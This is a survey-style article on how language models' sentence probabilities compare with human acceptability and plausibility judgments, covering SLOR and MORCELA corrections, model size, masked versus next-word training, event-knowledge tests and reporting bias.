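Suppose "yak" is 100 times rarer than "cat" in text overall. SLOR scores "I saw a yak" and "I saw a cat" equally only if the model also makes "yak" 100 times less probable than "cat" after "I saw a". If the model makes it only 20 times less probable, SLOR overcorrects for the word's rarity and scores the yak sentence higher. A β of 0.65 makes the scores equal, because 100^0.65 is about 20.

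The constant γ raises the scores of short sentences more than those of long ones. A γ of 12 adds 2.4 to the score of a five-token sentence and 0.6 to that of a 20-token sentence. A positive γ therefore means that dividing by length overcorrects. One likely reason is that the hard-to-predict first words lower the total log-probability of short and long sentences by about the same amount, but a short sentence has fewer tokens to average it over.

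### Larger models and acceptability ratings

Tjuatja and colleagues tested two families of autoregressive models, Pythia and Meta's OPT. Within each family, all the models were trained on the same text. Pythia has nine sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and they used seven sizes of OPT, from 125 million to 30 billion. Each model was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

The ratings came from an earlier study by Jon Sprouse and two colleagues, in which native English speakers in the United States rated example sentences from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* from 1 to 7. Tjuatja and colleagues used 1,450 of these sentences, with the ratings adjusted in the usual way for how each person used the scale, so that the average is 0. "It is silly for one to sing in the shower" scored 1.19, "Tanya danced with as handsome a boy as her father" scored 0.00, and "It seems a cat to be in the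 tree" scored −1.11. The acceptable and unacceptable sentences in each pair were equally plausible, so the results don't show whether larger models are better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones.

The table gives the fitted values for some of the models and the correlation between MORCELA and the ratings. Tjuatja and colleagues calculated the correlations on sentences not used in the fitting, so the two extra fitted values can't raise the correlation just by fitting noise.

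| Model | Parameters | β | γ | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million | 0.892 | 8.2 | 0.375 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 0.830 | 9.8 | 0.569 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 0.756 | 11.0 | 0.613 |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 0.699 | 11.6 | 0.645 |
| Pythia | 12 billion | 0.645 | 11.6 | 0.664 |
| OPT | 125 million | 0.743 | 13.4 | 0.606 |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 0.657 | 14.1 | 0.637 |
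| OPT | 30 billion | 0.611 | 14.2 | 0.653 |

Larger models matched the ratings better, but most of the gain was among the smaller models. Going from 14 million to 1 billion parameters raised Pythia's correlation with the ratings by 0.27, while going from 1 billion to 12 billion raised it by only 0.02. Every model's correlation was well below 0.86, the correlation between the average ratings of two random halves of the raters. The largest Pythia model accounted for 44 percent of the variation in the ratings, while one half of the raters accounted for 74 percent of the variation in the other half's averages.

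The benefit of size is much harder to see with SLOR. Tjuatja and colleagues report the sum of squared errors between each score's predictions and the actual ratings. With SLOR, the sum is 677.4 for the Pythia model with 410 million parameters and 677.6 for the 12-billion-parameter model, so making the model 29 times larger did not reduce the error. With MORCELA's fitted corrections, it falls from 525.1 to 498.8. For the two largest Pythia models, the correlation with the ratings is roughly 0.33 for raw log-probability, 0.49 for SLOR and 0.66 for MORCELA.

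SLOR's main fault in this test was its length correction. For the largest Pythia model, fitting the length parameter γ alone reduced the error from 677.6 to 544.9, while fitting β alone reduced it only to 670.0. Fitting both reduced it to 498.8. The length correction may also explain why GPT-2 matched Lau and colleagues' 2020 ratings much better with PenLP, which has a milder length correction, than with SLOR.

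The fitted β is below 1 for every model and gets smaller as the models grow. Tjuatja and colleagues suspected that larger models need less correction for rare words because they use context better. For example, the name of a chemical compound is rare in text as a whole but predictable in an article about that compound. They ran the Pythia models on about 100 million tokens of held-out text and measured how steeply each model's predictions worsened as tokens became rarer. Larger models' predictions worsened less steeply, and models with this gentler decline generally had a lower β and matched the ratings better. This supports the explanation, although model size could cause both trends in some other way.

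The corrections are less practical than SLOR because researchers need human ratings to fit them, and SLOR needs none. Tjuatja and colleagues warn that the best values may change with a larger and more varied set of sentences. They used only English examples that linguists had chosen to illustrate points of grammar, so a β of 0.645 may not suit translated Wikipedia sentences.

Size has the opposite effect on at least one other measure of human language processing. Oh and Schuler found in 2023 that larger models predict people's reading times less well, and they and a colleague later traced this to rare words, which large models predict too easily. Tjuatja and colleagues suggest that a word's rarity affects how long people take to read it more than how acceptable they find the sentence.

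### Metaphors, where size can help or hurt

If that suggestion is right, the effect of size should depend on whether word frequency influences the human judgment. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (Momen, Sitter and colleagues, 2026) found a pattern of this kind in judgments of how novel a metaphor is. "Attack an argument" is a conventional metaphor that dictionaries list, while "the arrested water" is more original. The researchers tested whether each model's surprisal at the metaphorical word was higher for novel metaphors.

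Momen and colleagues used two kinds of data. The first is a collection of published texts and conversations containing 15,155 metaphorical nouns, verbs and other content words. In an earlier study, annotators had looked at these words four at a time and picked the most novel and the most conventional. The second kind is sentences written to contain a conventional or a novel metaphor. For each of 104 words, two linguists had written one sentence of each type, both ending in that word. Momen and colleagues also had GPT-4o write 200 sentences using ten words, half with conventional metaphors and half with novel ones.

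The table gives the probability that a random novel metaphor has higher surprisal than a random conventional one, minus the probability of the reverse. A value of 0 means neither kind tends to have higher surprisal, and 1 means every novel metaphor has higher surprisal than every conventional one.

| Model | Published texts | Linguists' sentences | GPT-4o's sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 0.638 | 0.276 | 0.511 |
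| GPT-2, largest | 0.566 | 0.414 | 0.587 |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 0.532 | 0.450 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.488 | 0.483 | 0.557 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.598 | 0.374 | 0.382 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.470 | 0.504 | 0.536 |

On the published texts, larger models matched human judgments less well in all three families. On the constructed sentences, larger models matched them better, except that the second-largest GPT-2 did better than the largest on the sentences GPT-4o wrote. Momen and colleagues point to word frequency as the explanation. In published text, novel metaphors tend to involve rarer words, so the strong effect of rare words on a small model's probabilities helps it. In the constructed sentences, the same word appears in both a conventional and a novel metaphor, so its frequency can't help distinguish them.

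This fits the falling β in the acceptability study, but Momen and colleagues did not test it by controlling for word frequency in the published texts. The datasets also differ in other ways, including that GPT-4o, rather than people, labeled what was novel. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that a bigger model's probabilities are generally closer to people's judgments.

Momen and colleagues also gave the autoregressive models the words after the metaphor by showing each sentence twice, first with a blank in place of the metaphorical word and then in full. For GPT-2, this improved the match on the published texts and worsened it on the constructed sentences. This prompt is a workaround, however, and a fairer test would use models trained to predict a word from the text on both sides.

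### Next-word and masked prediction in one network

Charpentier and Samuel (2024), in *GPT or BERT*, trained a single transformer, GPT-BERT, on both next-token and masked-token prediction. GPT-2 predicts the fifth token from its output at the fourth position, whereas BERT predicts a hidden fifth token from its output at the fifth. Charpentier and Samuel moved the masked prediction back by one position, so that the output at the fourth position predicts the fifth token under both objectives.

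A network trained on both masked and next-word prediction can score a sentence from left to right, like GPT-2, or with a pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL), like BERT. Charpentier and Samuel varied the mix of the two objectives, kept everything else the same, and tested the resulting models on the English minimal pairs of BLiMP. With PLL scoring, the best mix was seven parts masked training to one part next-word training, while more even mixes did best with left-to-right scoring.

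Adding 6.25 percent masked training to next-word training raised BLiMP accuracy by 4.2 points when each word was scored using the words on both sides of it. The gain is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that learned only next-word prediction was never trained to use the words that follow.

GPT-BERT was developed for BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The organizers chose these limits because children hear fewer than 100 million words by age 13. BabyLM's grammar tests, including BLiMP, count how often a model gives the higher score to the better sentence of a pair. They do not measure correlation with graded ratings, so they can't show whether a model's scores match how much worse one sentence sounds than another. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the current competition's tests, and even the human likeness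 category covers only reading times and the age at which children learn words.

GPT-BERT won both text tracks of the BabyLM Challenge in 2024. Trained on 100 million words, it got 86.1 percent of the BLiMP pairs right. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) notes that this is within 2.5 points of the agreement between individual people and the labels. The organizers' own models scored 73.1 percent for one trained on next-word prediction and 69.2 percent for a masked one. But Charpentier and Samuel, who created GPT-BERT, say that most of this gap may exist because the organizers' models were trained with less computation. LTG-BERT, the masked model from 2023 on which GPT-BERT is based, had already scored 85.3 percent.

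Even that 0.8-point difference is uncertain, because the two models learned from different texts and the organizers had filtered the test pairs slightly differently. Charpentier and Samuel also adjusted how sharply each model's probabilities favored its top predictions, and reported the setting that worked best on BLiMP. This raised two-sided scores by about 2 points on average but barely raised left-to-right scores.

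Hu, Mueller and colleagues used a regression to compare the 64 models entered in 2024. Models trained with more computation did significantly better, but the type of network made no significant difference, and the best recurrent network scored about as well as many transformers. In a second regression, entries with a new training objective scored 4.5 points higher on average. The entries were not a controlled experiment, though, and teams that invented an objective may have been more skilled in other ways.

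The mixed objective did not clearly win in later competitions. In *Mask and You Shall Receive* (2025), a purely masked model scored 71.4 percent on BLiMP after training on 10 million words, against 70.4 percent for the organizers' GPT-BERT. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) identifies this masked model as the winner of the 10-million-word track for language tasks in 2025. In *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), the two best systems used BERT-type networks and the third used a GPT-type one.

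*Looped GPT-BERT* (Fan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) lists BLiMP scores of 65.2 percent for the 2026 BabyLM organizers' GPT-2 and 71.7 percent for their GPT-BERT, which is trained on a mixed objective and has only a quarter as many parameters. The organizers' call for papers, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), describes GPT-2 as a "naive" baseline, so the two models were not equally well tuned and the gap may not be due only to the objective.

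Fan and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled test, training the same 12-layer network on the same 7.5 million words with different mixes of next-word and masked-word prediction. Scored from left to right, the network trained on equal amounts of each got 63.8 percent of BLiMP pairs right, and the one trained on three parts next-word to one part masked-word prediction got 70.5 percent. This is weak evidence against masked training, because left-to-right scoring relies on next-word prediction, which the second network was trained on more. The gap also shrank to 1.1 points in one variant of the network, and they trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be chance.

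The same experiments separate the number of parameters from the amount of computation, which usually increase together with model size. Fan and colleagues built a four-layer network and passed each sentence through its layers repeatedly. With the mix that favored next-word training, accuracy was 65.1 percent after one pass and 71.2 percent after three, slightly above the 12-layer network, which had about two and a half times as many parameters. Larger models may therefore do better on minimal pairs partly because they perform more steps of computation.

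### GPT-2 and GPT-BERT on Romanian

Popa and colleagues trained GPT-2 and GPT-BERT on the same Romanian text, five times each, and tested them on BLiMP-RO, their benchmark of minimal pairs. The 493 pairs written by linguists cover 50 grammatical phenomena, many of which English lacks. For example, Romanian requires a second negative in "Nimeni nu a venit" ("Nobody came", literally "nobody not has come").

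The training text came from captions of children's videos (up to 10 million words) and from the Romanian part of the 45-language collection in *BabyBabelLM* (Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues, 2025). The collection combines speech to children, children's books and film subtitles, and its Romanian part has the content of about a million English words. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model got right with SLOR. GPT-BERT's two columns are for the same trained networks.

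| Training text | GPT-2 | GPT-BERT, left to right | GPT-BERT, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, 1 million words | 64.6 | 70.1 | 71.7 |
| BabyBabelLM, 1 million words | 65.2 | 71.1 | 73.0 |
| Captions, 10 million words | 72.5 | 77.5 | 79.4 |

GPT-BERT was 5 to 6 points ahead of GPT-2 even when it used only the preceding words, and using later words too added nearly 2 more. On a larger set that adds 5,942 machine-written pairs checked by people, GPT-2 gained 8.6 points for each tenfold increase in training text. GPT-BERT led by 4.7 points on that set after training on 800,000 words of captions, roughly what GPT-2 would have gained from three or four times as much text. Its lead fell to 1.8 points after the full 8.2 million words. When both models were trained on 238,600 words of speech to children, GPT-2 led 53.1 percent to 50.5, though neither did much better than guessing.

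The two models differed in more than their training objective. GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and read up to 1,024 tokens at a time, while GPT-BERT had a vocabulary of about 16,000 and read up to 128. The researchers also trained them with different optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's parameters during training, and GPT-BERT's network includes improvements to the transformer design. Popa and colleagues acknowledge that architecture, tokenization and objective may all influence the results.

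People chose the intended sentence 96 percent of the time. RoGPT2, a Romanian GPT-2 trained on far more text, was right on 90.4 percent of the pairs, and the masked model RoBERT on 92.3 percent. RoGPT2 has 124 million parameters, while two multilingual models with 7 and 9 billion reached only 82 percent, so training data can matter more than size.

RoBERT leads RoGPT2 by 1.9 points with SLOR and by 3.5 points with the average log-probability per token, but RoGPT2 leads by 1.4 points with the plain sum of log-probabilities. Both models also have specific weaknesses that don't show in the averages. On Romanian counterparts of "Who does Amanda find Lucille while thinking about?", people were right 99.4 percent of the time and RoBERT 76.8 percent, while RoGPT2 was close to guessing at 52.8 percent.

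Popa and colleagues note that a forced choice doesn't measure how acceptable each sentence is on its own. This limit applies to every GPT-BERT result above. A model could rank every pair correctly and still give many bad sentences higher scores than good ones from other pairs.

### Comparisons that are still missing

Size has been studied more than training objective. In the Pythia and OPT families, larger models matched people's acceptability ratings more closely, but there was little gain beyond about a billion parameters. All of these models processed text from left to right, and the largest, from 2022, had 30 billion parameters. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with a family of masked models, so it is unknown whether size helps them as much.

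The evidence on training objective is weaker. A network trained on both next-word and masked prediction can order minimal pairs well, and it usually does a little better when it can use the words on both sides. This supports Lau and colleagues' conclusion from XLNet that two-sided context helps. However, neither next-word nor masked training has a consistent lead, and the differences are often smaller than the effect of changing how sentences are scored or adding training text. The comparison of BabyLM entries gives no strong reason to think that transformers have an advantage when the amount of text is small, but it doesn't rule out an advantage at the scale of GPT-2.

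The missing experiment is to train three versions of one network on the same text, using next-word prediction, masked prediction and a mixture of the two, and correlate each version's scores with graded human ratings of single sentences. This should take little compute, since the networks in Fan and colleagues' study had at most 30 million parameters. Researchers have already collected suitable ratings, along with sentence pairs, for the Dutch and Turkish versions of BLiMP.

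Each version would need its own fitted corrections for length and word frequency. A masked model probably needs a smaller γ than GPT-2, since it doesn't assign lower probabilities to a sentence's first words than to the rest. A single fixed formula could therefore favor one objective for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned.

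## Likely, unlikely and impossible events

Most of the sentence pairs used in the tests of model size and training objective were written by linguists to differ in grammar, and the two sentences in a pair usually describe equally plausible events. To test whether a model's probabilities also reflect what tends to happen in the world, researchers keep the grammar constant and change the event. The fullest study of this kind is *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022), published in *Cognitive Science* in 2023.

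### Three sets of pairs

The largest set, EventsAdapt, has 391 pairs of short sentences, in which one sentence swaps the subject and object of the other. In 128 pairs a person acts on a thing, as in "The teacher bought the laptop", and the swap usually produces an impossible event, such as "The laptop bought the teacher". In 129 pairs both participants are animate, as in "The nanny tutored the boy", and the swapped version, "The boy tutored the nanny", is unlikely but possible. The other 134 pairs are controls that are plausible both ways, such as a cheerleader kissing a quarterback. Both sentences in a pair contain the same words in a different order, so word frequency and length can't favor either one.

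DTFit, a set of 395 sentence pairs, changes the object instead, as in "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The smallest set has 38 pairs, each swapping the two animate participants in an event with clear roles, such as a cop arresting a criminal.

For EventsAdapt, Mechanical Turk workers rated how likely each event was to occur in the real world, on a scale from 1 to 7. Kauf and colleagues kept 658 of 966 participants, which left about 23 usable ratings per sentence. Among other requirements, participants had to rate the possible events at least a point higher than the impossible ones, so people's perfect accuracy on the impossible events below partly reflects this filter. For DTFit, an earlier team had asked questions such as how common it is for an actor to win an award.

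### Which sentence of a pair scores higher

Kauf and colleagues tested three autoregressive models: MPT (30 billion parameters, released in 2023), GPT-J (6 billion) and the largest GPT-2. They also tested the larger versions of RoBERTa and BERT, which they scored with word-level PLL. A model was right about a pair if it gave the plausible sentence the higher score, and people were right if they gave that sentence the higher average rating.

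| | Impossible events (laptop) | Unlikely events (nanny) | DTFit (award) | Clear roles (cop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| MPT | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| GPT-J | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| GPT-2 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| RoBERTa | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| BERT | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

Every model was 13 to 22 points less accurate on unlikely events than on impossible ones, while people were only 5 points less accurate. With 129 pairs, an accuracy near 0.77 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the differences among GPT-J, GPT-2, RoBERTa and BERT on unlikely events could be due to chance. The models' gap between unlikely and impossible events is too large to be due to chance.

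Much simpler systems can detect many of the impossible events. The Structured Distributional Model (SDM) uses associations from grammatically analyzed text to find which nouns usually fill a role alongside the other words in the sentence, then measures how similar the actual noun is to them. It was right on 90 percent of the impossible-event pairs but did no better than chance on the unlikely ones. A small LSTM trained on a million words scored 80 percent on the impossible events and performed at chance on the unlikely ones. Two simpler measures of how well nouns fit a verb scored 73 and 66 percent on impossible events, and only the first beat chance on unlikely ones, with 62 percent. Verbs like "buy" require an animate subject, a requirement linguists call a selectional restriction. Text contains plenty of evidence for it, because "bought" almost never has an inanimate subject like "laptop".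 No rule that general excludes a boy tutoring a nanny, which is unlikely but possible.

An earlier comparison was less favorable to transformers. *Did the Cat Drink the Coffee?* (Pedinotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2021) found that transformers were only about as good as SDM at judging how well a word fits an event, and that their predictions often depended on frequent words, common word combinations and syntactic patterns. The study scored the prediction of a single word, which Kauf and colleagues argue can underestimate a model. For example, a model that divides its probability between "computer" and "PC" gives each of them less.

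Kauf and colleagues used DTFit and the cop pairs to check whether something other than likelihood explains the gap. The unlikely events in EventsAdapt involve two animate participants, and the impossible ones don't. In both sentences of a DTFit pair, a person or animal acts on a thing, and the models still averaged 0.89, against 0.96 on impossible events. This comparison is imperfect because the two sentences in a DTFit pair contain different words. All five models scored "The child drank the beer" above "The child drank the coke", and "The policeman hit the ball" above "The policeman hit the demonstrator". "Drank the beer" and "hit the ball" are familiar phrases whatever the subject, which may explain the errors.

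Another possibility is that the unlikely pairs are less clear. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, people's ratings of the two sentences differed by 0.78 on average for impossible events but by only 0.38 for unlikely ones. In seven of the 129 unlikely pairs, people's average ratings contradicted the researchers' label. For example, people found it slightly more plausible that a dentist assisted an orderly than the reverse. The models were also right more often when people's ratings differed more. But unclear pairs can't account for all the errors. People's ratings differed by 0.76 on the cop pairs, almost as much as on the impossible events, and the models averaged 0.85. Only one of the five models gave "The craftsman taught the trainee" a higher score than "The trainee taught the craftsman", although people rated the first much higher.

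### Why the scores don't track the ratings

A model can order every pair correctly even when its scores are a poor guide to which sentences are plausible. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Sentence | Rating | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| The nanny tutored the boy | 6.5 | −34 |
| The boy tutored the nanny | 2.8 | −36 |
| The orthodontist examined the haberdasher | 6.3 | −52 |
| The haberdasher examined the orthodontist | 3.0 | −53 |

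The model gets both pairs right, so its accuracy is 100 percent. But its scores correlate with the ratings at only 0.09, because both nanny sentences score far above both orthodontist sentences. Rare words like "orthodontist" lower a sentence's probability without making the event less plausible.

The real scores show the same pattern. Averaged over the five models, their correlation with people's ratings was 0.59 for sentences in the impossible-event pairs, which accounts for about 35 percent of the variation in ratings. For sentences in the unlikely-event pairs, the correlation was 0.17, which accounts for about 3 percent.

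Kauf and colleagues also compared the scores of each sentence and its swapped version. If plausibility determined the scores, a sentence with a high score would tend to have a swapped version with a low one. People's ratings were weakly negatively correlated for impossible events (−0.29) and not significantly correlated for unlikely ones. The models' scores were always positively correlated, from 0.57 for RoBERTa on impossible events to 0.95 for BERT on unlikely ones. The models' scores therefore depend largely on which words a sentence contains, regardless of who does what to whom.

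A regression separated the effects of plausibility, sentence length and word frequency. For unlikely events, implausibility lowered people's ratings by 0.38 on the 0-to-1 scale and the models' scores by an average of 0.07. Every model gave longer sentences lower scores, and several also gave higher scores to sentences whose subjects and objects were common words. Neither length nor word frequency significantly affected people's ratings.

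Kauf and colleagues used total log-probabilities, or the word-level PLL total, without correcting for length or word frequency. Such corrections greatly raised the models' correlations with acceptability ratings and would probably raise the 0.17 too. They would not improve accuracy on the swapped pairs, because they would change both sentences' scores by the same amount.

### Passives, synonyms and size

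If a model's scores reflect how plausible an event is, they should stay about the same when the wording changes. Kauf and colleagues compared active sentences with their passive versions, such as "The laptop was bought by the teacher". People's ratings of the two versions correlated at 0.96, and the models' scores at 0.79 to 0.93. They also replaced the main words with near-synonyms, as in "The instructor purchased the computer". People's ratings correlated at 0.90, but the models' scores only at 0.27 to 0.56.

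The result for passives is weaker evidence of knowledge about events than it appears. An active sentence and its passive version share their nouns and verb, so a model whose scores depended only on how common those words are would also score them consistently. BERT had the highest correlation across active and passive versions and the lowest across synonyms, as one would expect if its scores depend heavily on the specific words. The models ordered the swapped passive sentences about as accurately as the active ones, which is better evidence that they can work out who did what to whom.

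Across seven autoregressive models, from an 82-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to MPT, accuracy on unlikely events rose steadily with size but remained below the human level even at 30 billion parameters. Accuracy on impossible events was high throughout. The larger models were also trained on more text, about 40 gigabytes for GPT-2 and a terabyte for MPT, so the gain may come from either model size or the amount of training text. Kauf and colleagues left out models with further training beyond text prediction, but other researchers have since tested instruction-tuned models on the same sentences.

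### Impossible against merely improbable

In EventsAdapt, an impossible event always competes with an ordinary one. A model could therefore prefer the teacher who buys a laptop because such purchases are common, without distinguishing the impossible from the unusual. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, James Michaelov and three colleagues compared impossible events with events that are possible but unusual. They also varied whether the deciding word is related in meaning to the rest of the sentence. One of their sentences begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the ..." and has five endings:

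| Ending | Event | Related to the rest of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | typical | yes |
| patient | possible, unusual | yes |
| guest | possible, unusual | no |
| medication | impossible | yes |
| stamp | impossible | no |

They tested 35 base models on 154 English pairs per comparison, and also used 57 Mandarin pairs to test the models that had learned Mandarin. The models usually gave "doctor" a higher probability than "stamp". They did worse when the possible event was unusual, and worse again when the impossible ending was related to the context. When "guest" competed with "medication", no model did better than chance, and the Yi and SmolLM models scored far below it. On average, the models preferred the impossible sentence in both languages.

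Training on more text did not fix this in the Pythia models. Michaelov and colleagues tested ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at 20 points in training. Accuracy on the other comparisons generally rose with training, but on this one it was never above chance, and the larger models seemed if anything to get worse as training went on.

The study covers only one kind of impossibility, in which an inanimate thing does what only a living being can do, and its sets are small. Word frequency also affected the results. Still, the study changes how to interpret the 93 to 98 percent scores in EventsAdapt. Both sentences in an EventsAdapt pair contain the same words, with two nouns swapped, so relatedness can't mislead a model much. When relatedness and possibility conflict, models' probabilities follow relatedness.

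Models seem to do better when the test words are not chosen to mislead them. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) used 70 phrases with four kinds of ending. In one example, a cake is baked inside an oven (probable), an airfryer (improbable), a freezer (impossible) or a sigh (inconceivable). Average surprisal rose in that order in three sizes of GPT-2 and two of Llama 3. A model based only on counts of word sequences in a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens could not separate the four kinds, so the neural models must do more than recall phrases from their training data.

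Fifty people rated how likely the events were on a scale from 0 to 100. The average ratings were 92 for probable events, 46 for improbable, 5 for impossible and 4 for inconceivable. Surprisal predicted these ratings well overall, but it varied widely among the impossible and inconceivable events, which people rated about equally low. People can tell these two kinds apart when asked to sort events into categories, so their likelihood ratings don't reflect everything they know about an event.

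### Plausibility inside the network

The probability a language model assigns to a sentence depends on how plausible the sentence is, but also on its length, how common its words are and how closely they are related. The model may still represent plausibility separately from these factors. A transformer computes a long list of numbers for each token at each layer, and researchers can look for a pattern in these numbers that distinguishes plausible from implausible sentences.

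Kauf and colleagues trained simple classifiers to label single sentences as plausible or implausible from the models' internal activations. On impossible-event pairs, such as a teacher buying a laptop and a laptop buying a teacher, classifiers using the models' later layers did about as well as one using people's average ratings. On unlikely events, the ratings classifier was right 84 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the one using MPT's later layers. Classifiers trained only on impossible-event pairs did much worse on unlikely events, at about 60 percent for MPT.

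Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, used a simpler method and compared it with probability directly. They took pairs from *Shades of Zero*, such as a probable and an impossible way to chill a drink, and recorded the list of numbers r that the network computes at the final period of each sentence. They then calculated

v = the average, over all pairs, of r(probable sentence) − r(impossible sentence)

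score(new sentence) = r(new sentence) · v

The dot multiplies the two lists position by position and adds the products. The probable sentence in a new pair should have the higher score. Lepori and colleagues computed a separate v for each pair of categories, chose the best layer by testing on held-out pairs, and applied the result to three other sets of sentences. These included the swapped sentences from EventsAdapt and the English sentences that Michaelov and colleagues used.

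In OLMo, Gemma and Llama models with at least 2 billion parameters, these scores distinguished the categories at least as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes much better. The advantage held on pairs with misleading words. In smaller models, including all sizes of GPT-2, the scores worked less well, and probability was better at separating probable from inconceivable events.

Lepori and colleagues also predicted the share of people who would call an event possible, using two regressions. One used three of the scores for each sentence, and the other used only the sentence's log-probability. For six events, the table shows both predictions, made with Gemma-2 (9 billion parameters), and the actual share.

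| Someone is about to ... | People who said "possible" | Predicted from internal scores | Predicted from probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for five hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for five days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for five years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Probability hardly distinguishes these events, while the internal scores follow people's answers closely, even for staying awake for five days, on which people were split. The internal scores had the advantage of using three numbers instead of one, but three numbers taken from random directions in the network, or from its main directions of variation, did worse. A more serious limitation is that the researchers needed labeled examples to find v, while probability requires none. The experiment shows that the network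 contains information about plausibility, but Lepori and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence that the model uses it when predicting words. They found that adding v to the network's numbers can change the text it generates.

### Two readings of a Turkish sentence

People often use plausibility to decide what an ambiguous sentence means. Karakaş (2026), in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, tested whether language models do the same with 40 Turkish sentences, including one that translates as "The bodyguard of the fashion model who ran away from reporters was very strong". In Turkish, the clause meaning "who ran away from reporters" comes before both nouns and can describe either the fashion model or the bodyguard. Both readings are possible, but a fashion model is more likely to flee reporters. Plausibility favored the owner or employer (here the fashion model) in 20 of the sentences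 and the other noun in the remaining 20.

Eighty-six native speakers read each sentence and quickly answered a question about who performed the action. They chose the "bodyguard" noun 26.3 percent of the time when plausibility was against it and 65.2 percent when plausibility favored it. Karakaş tested the models by comparing the average log-probability per token of two short continuations, each fitting only one reading of the sentence.

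| | Plausibility against | Plausibility in favor | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 26.3% | 65.2% | +38.9 |
| Turkish GPT-2 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion, Turkish | 50% | 60% | +10 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion, instruction-tuned | 90% | 70% | −20 |

The study is too small to support firm conclusions about any one model. It tested the two smaller models on 20 sentences of each kind and Qwen3 on only ten. A 95 percent interval for the DeepSeek model's shift runs from roughly −20 to +40, which includes both no effect and one as large as people's. For Turkish GPT-2 and Qwen3, the intervals exclude the human shift. People also answered a direct question, while the models scored continuations, and a continuation's wording affects its probability whichever reading it fits. Karakaş describes the two measures as parallel but not identical, and notes that the study did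 not test the strongest models for Turkish. The result agrees with findings in English that plausibility affects models' probabilities less than people's judgments, but it can't establish this for current models.

### Reporting bias

Even a perfect predictor of text would not rank events by how often they happen, because people write about some events much more than others. Gordon and Van Durme named this reporting bias in 2013. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats their example that motorcycle crashes may be more common than plane crashes, but the news mentions plane crashes far more. People also seldom write that grass is green. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) connects this to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give only as much information as the listener needs, and so leave out what everyone knows.

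The effect on probabilities follows from a simple product:

frequency in text ∝ frequency in the world × chance that someone writes about it

Suppose nannies tutor boys 1,000 times as often as boys tutor nannies, and people write about one in 100,000 of the ordinary lessons and one in 200 of the unusual ones (all invented figures). The ordinary event would then appear only twice as often in text. In a model that matched the text exactly, the log-probabilities of the two sentences would differ by 0.7, although the log-probabilities of the events differ by 6.9. If people wrote about one in 50 of the unusual lessons, the same model would give the sentence about the unlikely event the higher probability. Impossible events never happen, so outside fiction and jokes there are none to report, however newsworthy they would be.

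Kauf and colleagues offer reporting bias as one explanation of the gap in accuracy between impossible and unlikely events. This remains a hypothesis, because they did not count how often text describes the events in their sentences. Reporting bias is probably not the whole cause. Accuracy on unlikely events rose with model size and amount of training text, so smaller models had not learned everything that can be learned from text about which events are likely. The models' internal representations also suggest that reporting bias is not the whole cause, since they too come from text alone.

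Research on colors has measured reporting bias more directly. *The World of an Octopus* asked people for the typical colors of objects and compared their answers with the colors mentioned in text. On most measures, the text matched people's answers better for objects that come in several colors than for objects with one typical color, which writers have little reason to mention. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, note that earlier studies found that smaller models such as RoBERTa and GPT-2 amplify the bias. When they asked two much larger models, PaLM and GPT-3, for objects' typical colors, the answers were significantly closer to people's. Larger models can therefore overcome some reporting bias, at least for a simple property that they can also infer from indirect evidence.

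Whether the bias counts as an error depends on the question people were asked. Golan and colleagues asked which sentence a person would be more likely to encounter, so a sentence about an unusual event that people often write about is a fair answer. Kauf and colleagues asked how likely the event was to occur, so the same high probability would be wrong.

Readers seem to know that writers favor the unusual, and they adjust for it in a way that language models' probabilities do not. Liu, Oh and Demberg (2026), in *Unpredictable But Expected*, used sentences from reading experiments in which the context leads people to expect something newsworthy. When told that Mary is a surprising person, people read about her digging a hole with a fork more easily than with a shovel, though the difference appears at the end of the sentence. The researchers measured surprisal in nine Llama and Qwen models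 of up to 70 billion parameters. The models gave "fork" a higher probability after "surprising" than after "boring", but they still gave "shovel" a higher probability than "fork". The same ordering held in all nine models for each of the four kinds of context, whether or not the models had further training after text prediction.

These reading times measure ease of processing, not judged plausibility. But Liu and colleagues' explanation applies to any comparison of single sentences. A surprising person might dig with a fork, a spoon, a frying pan or countless other things, so a reader can expect something odd without expecting any one of them. A model has to divide its probability among them all, so each odd object gets only a small share, while "shovel" has few ordinary alternatives.

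## Instruction-tuned models and direct questions

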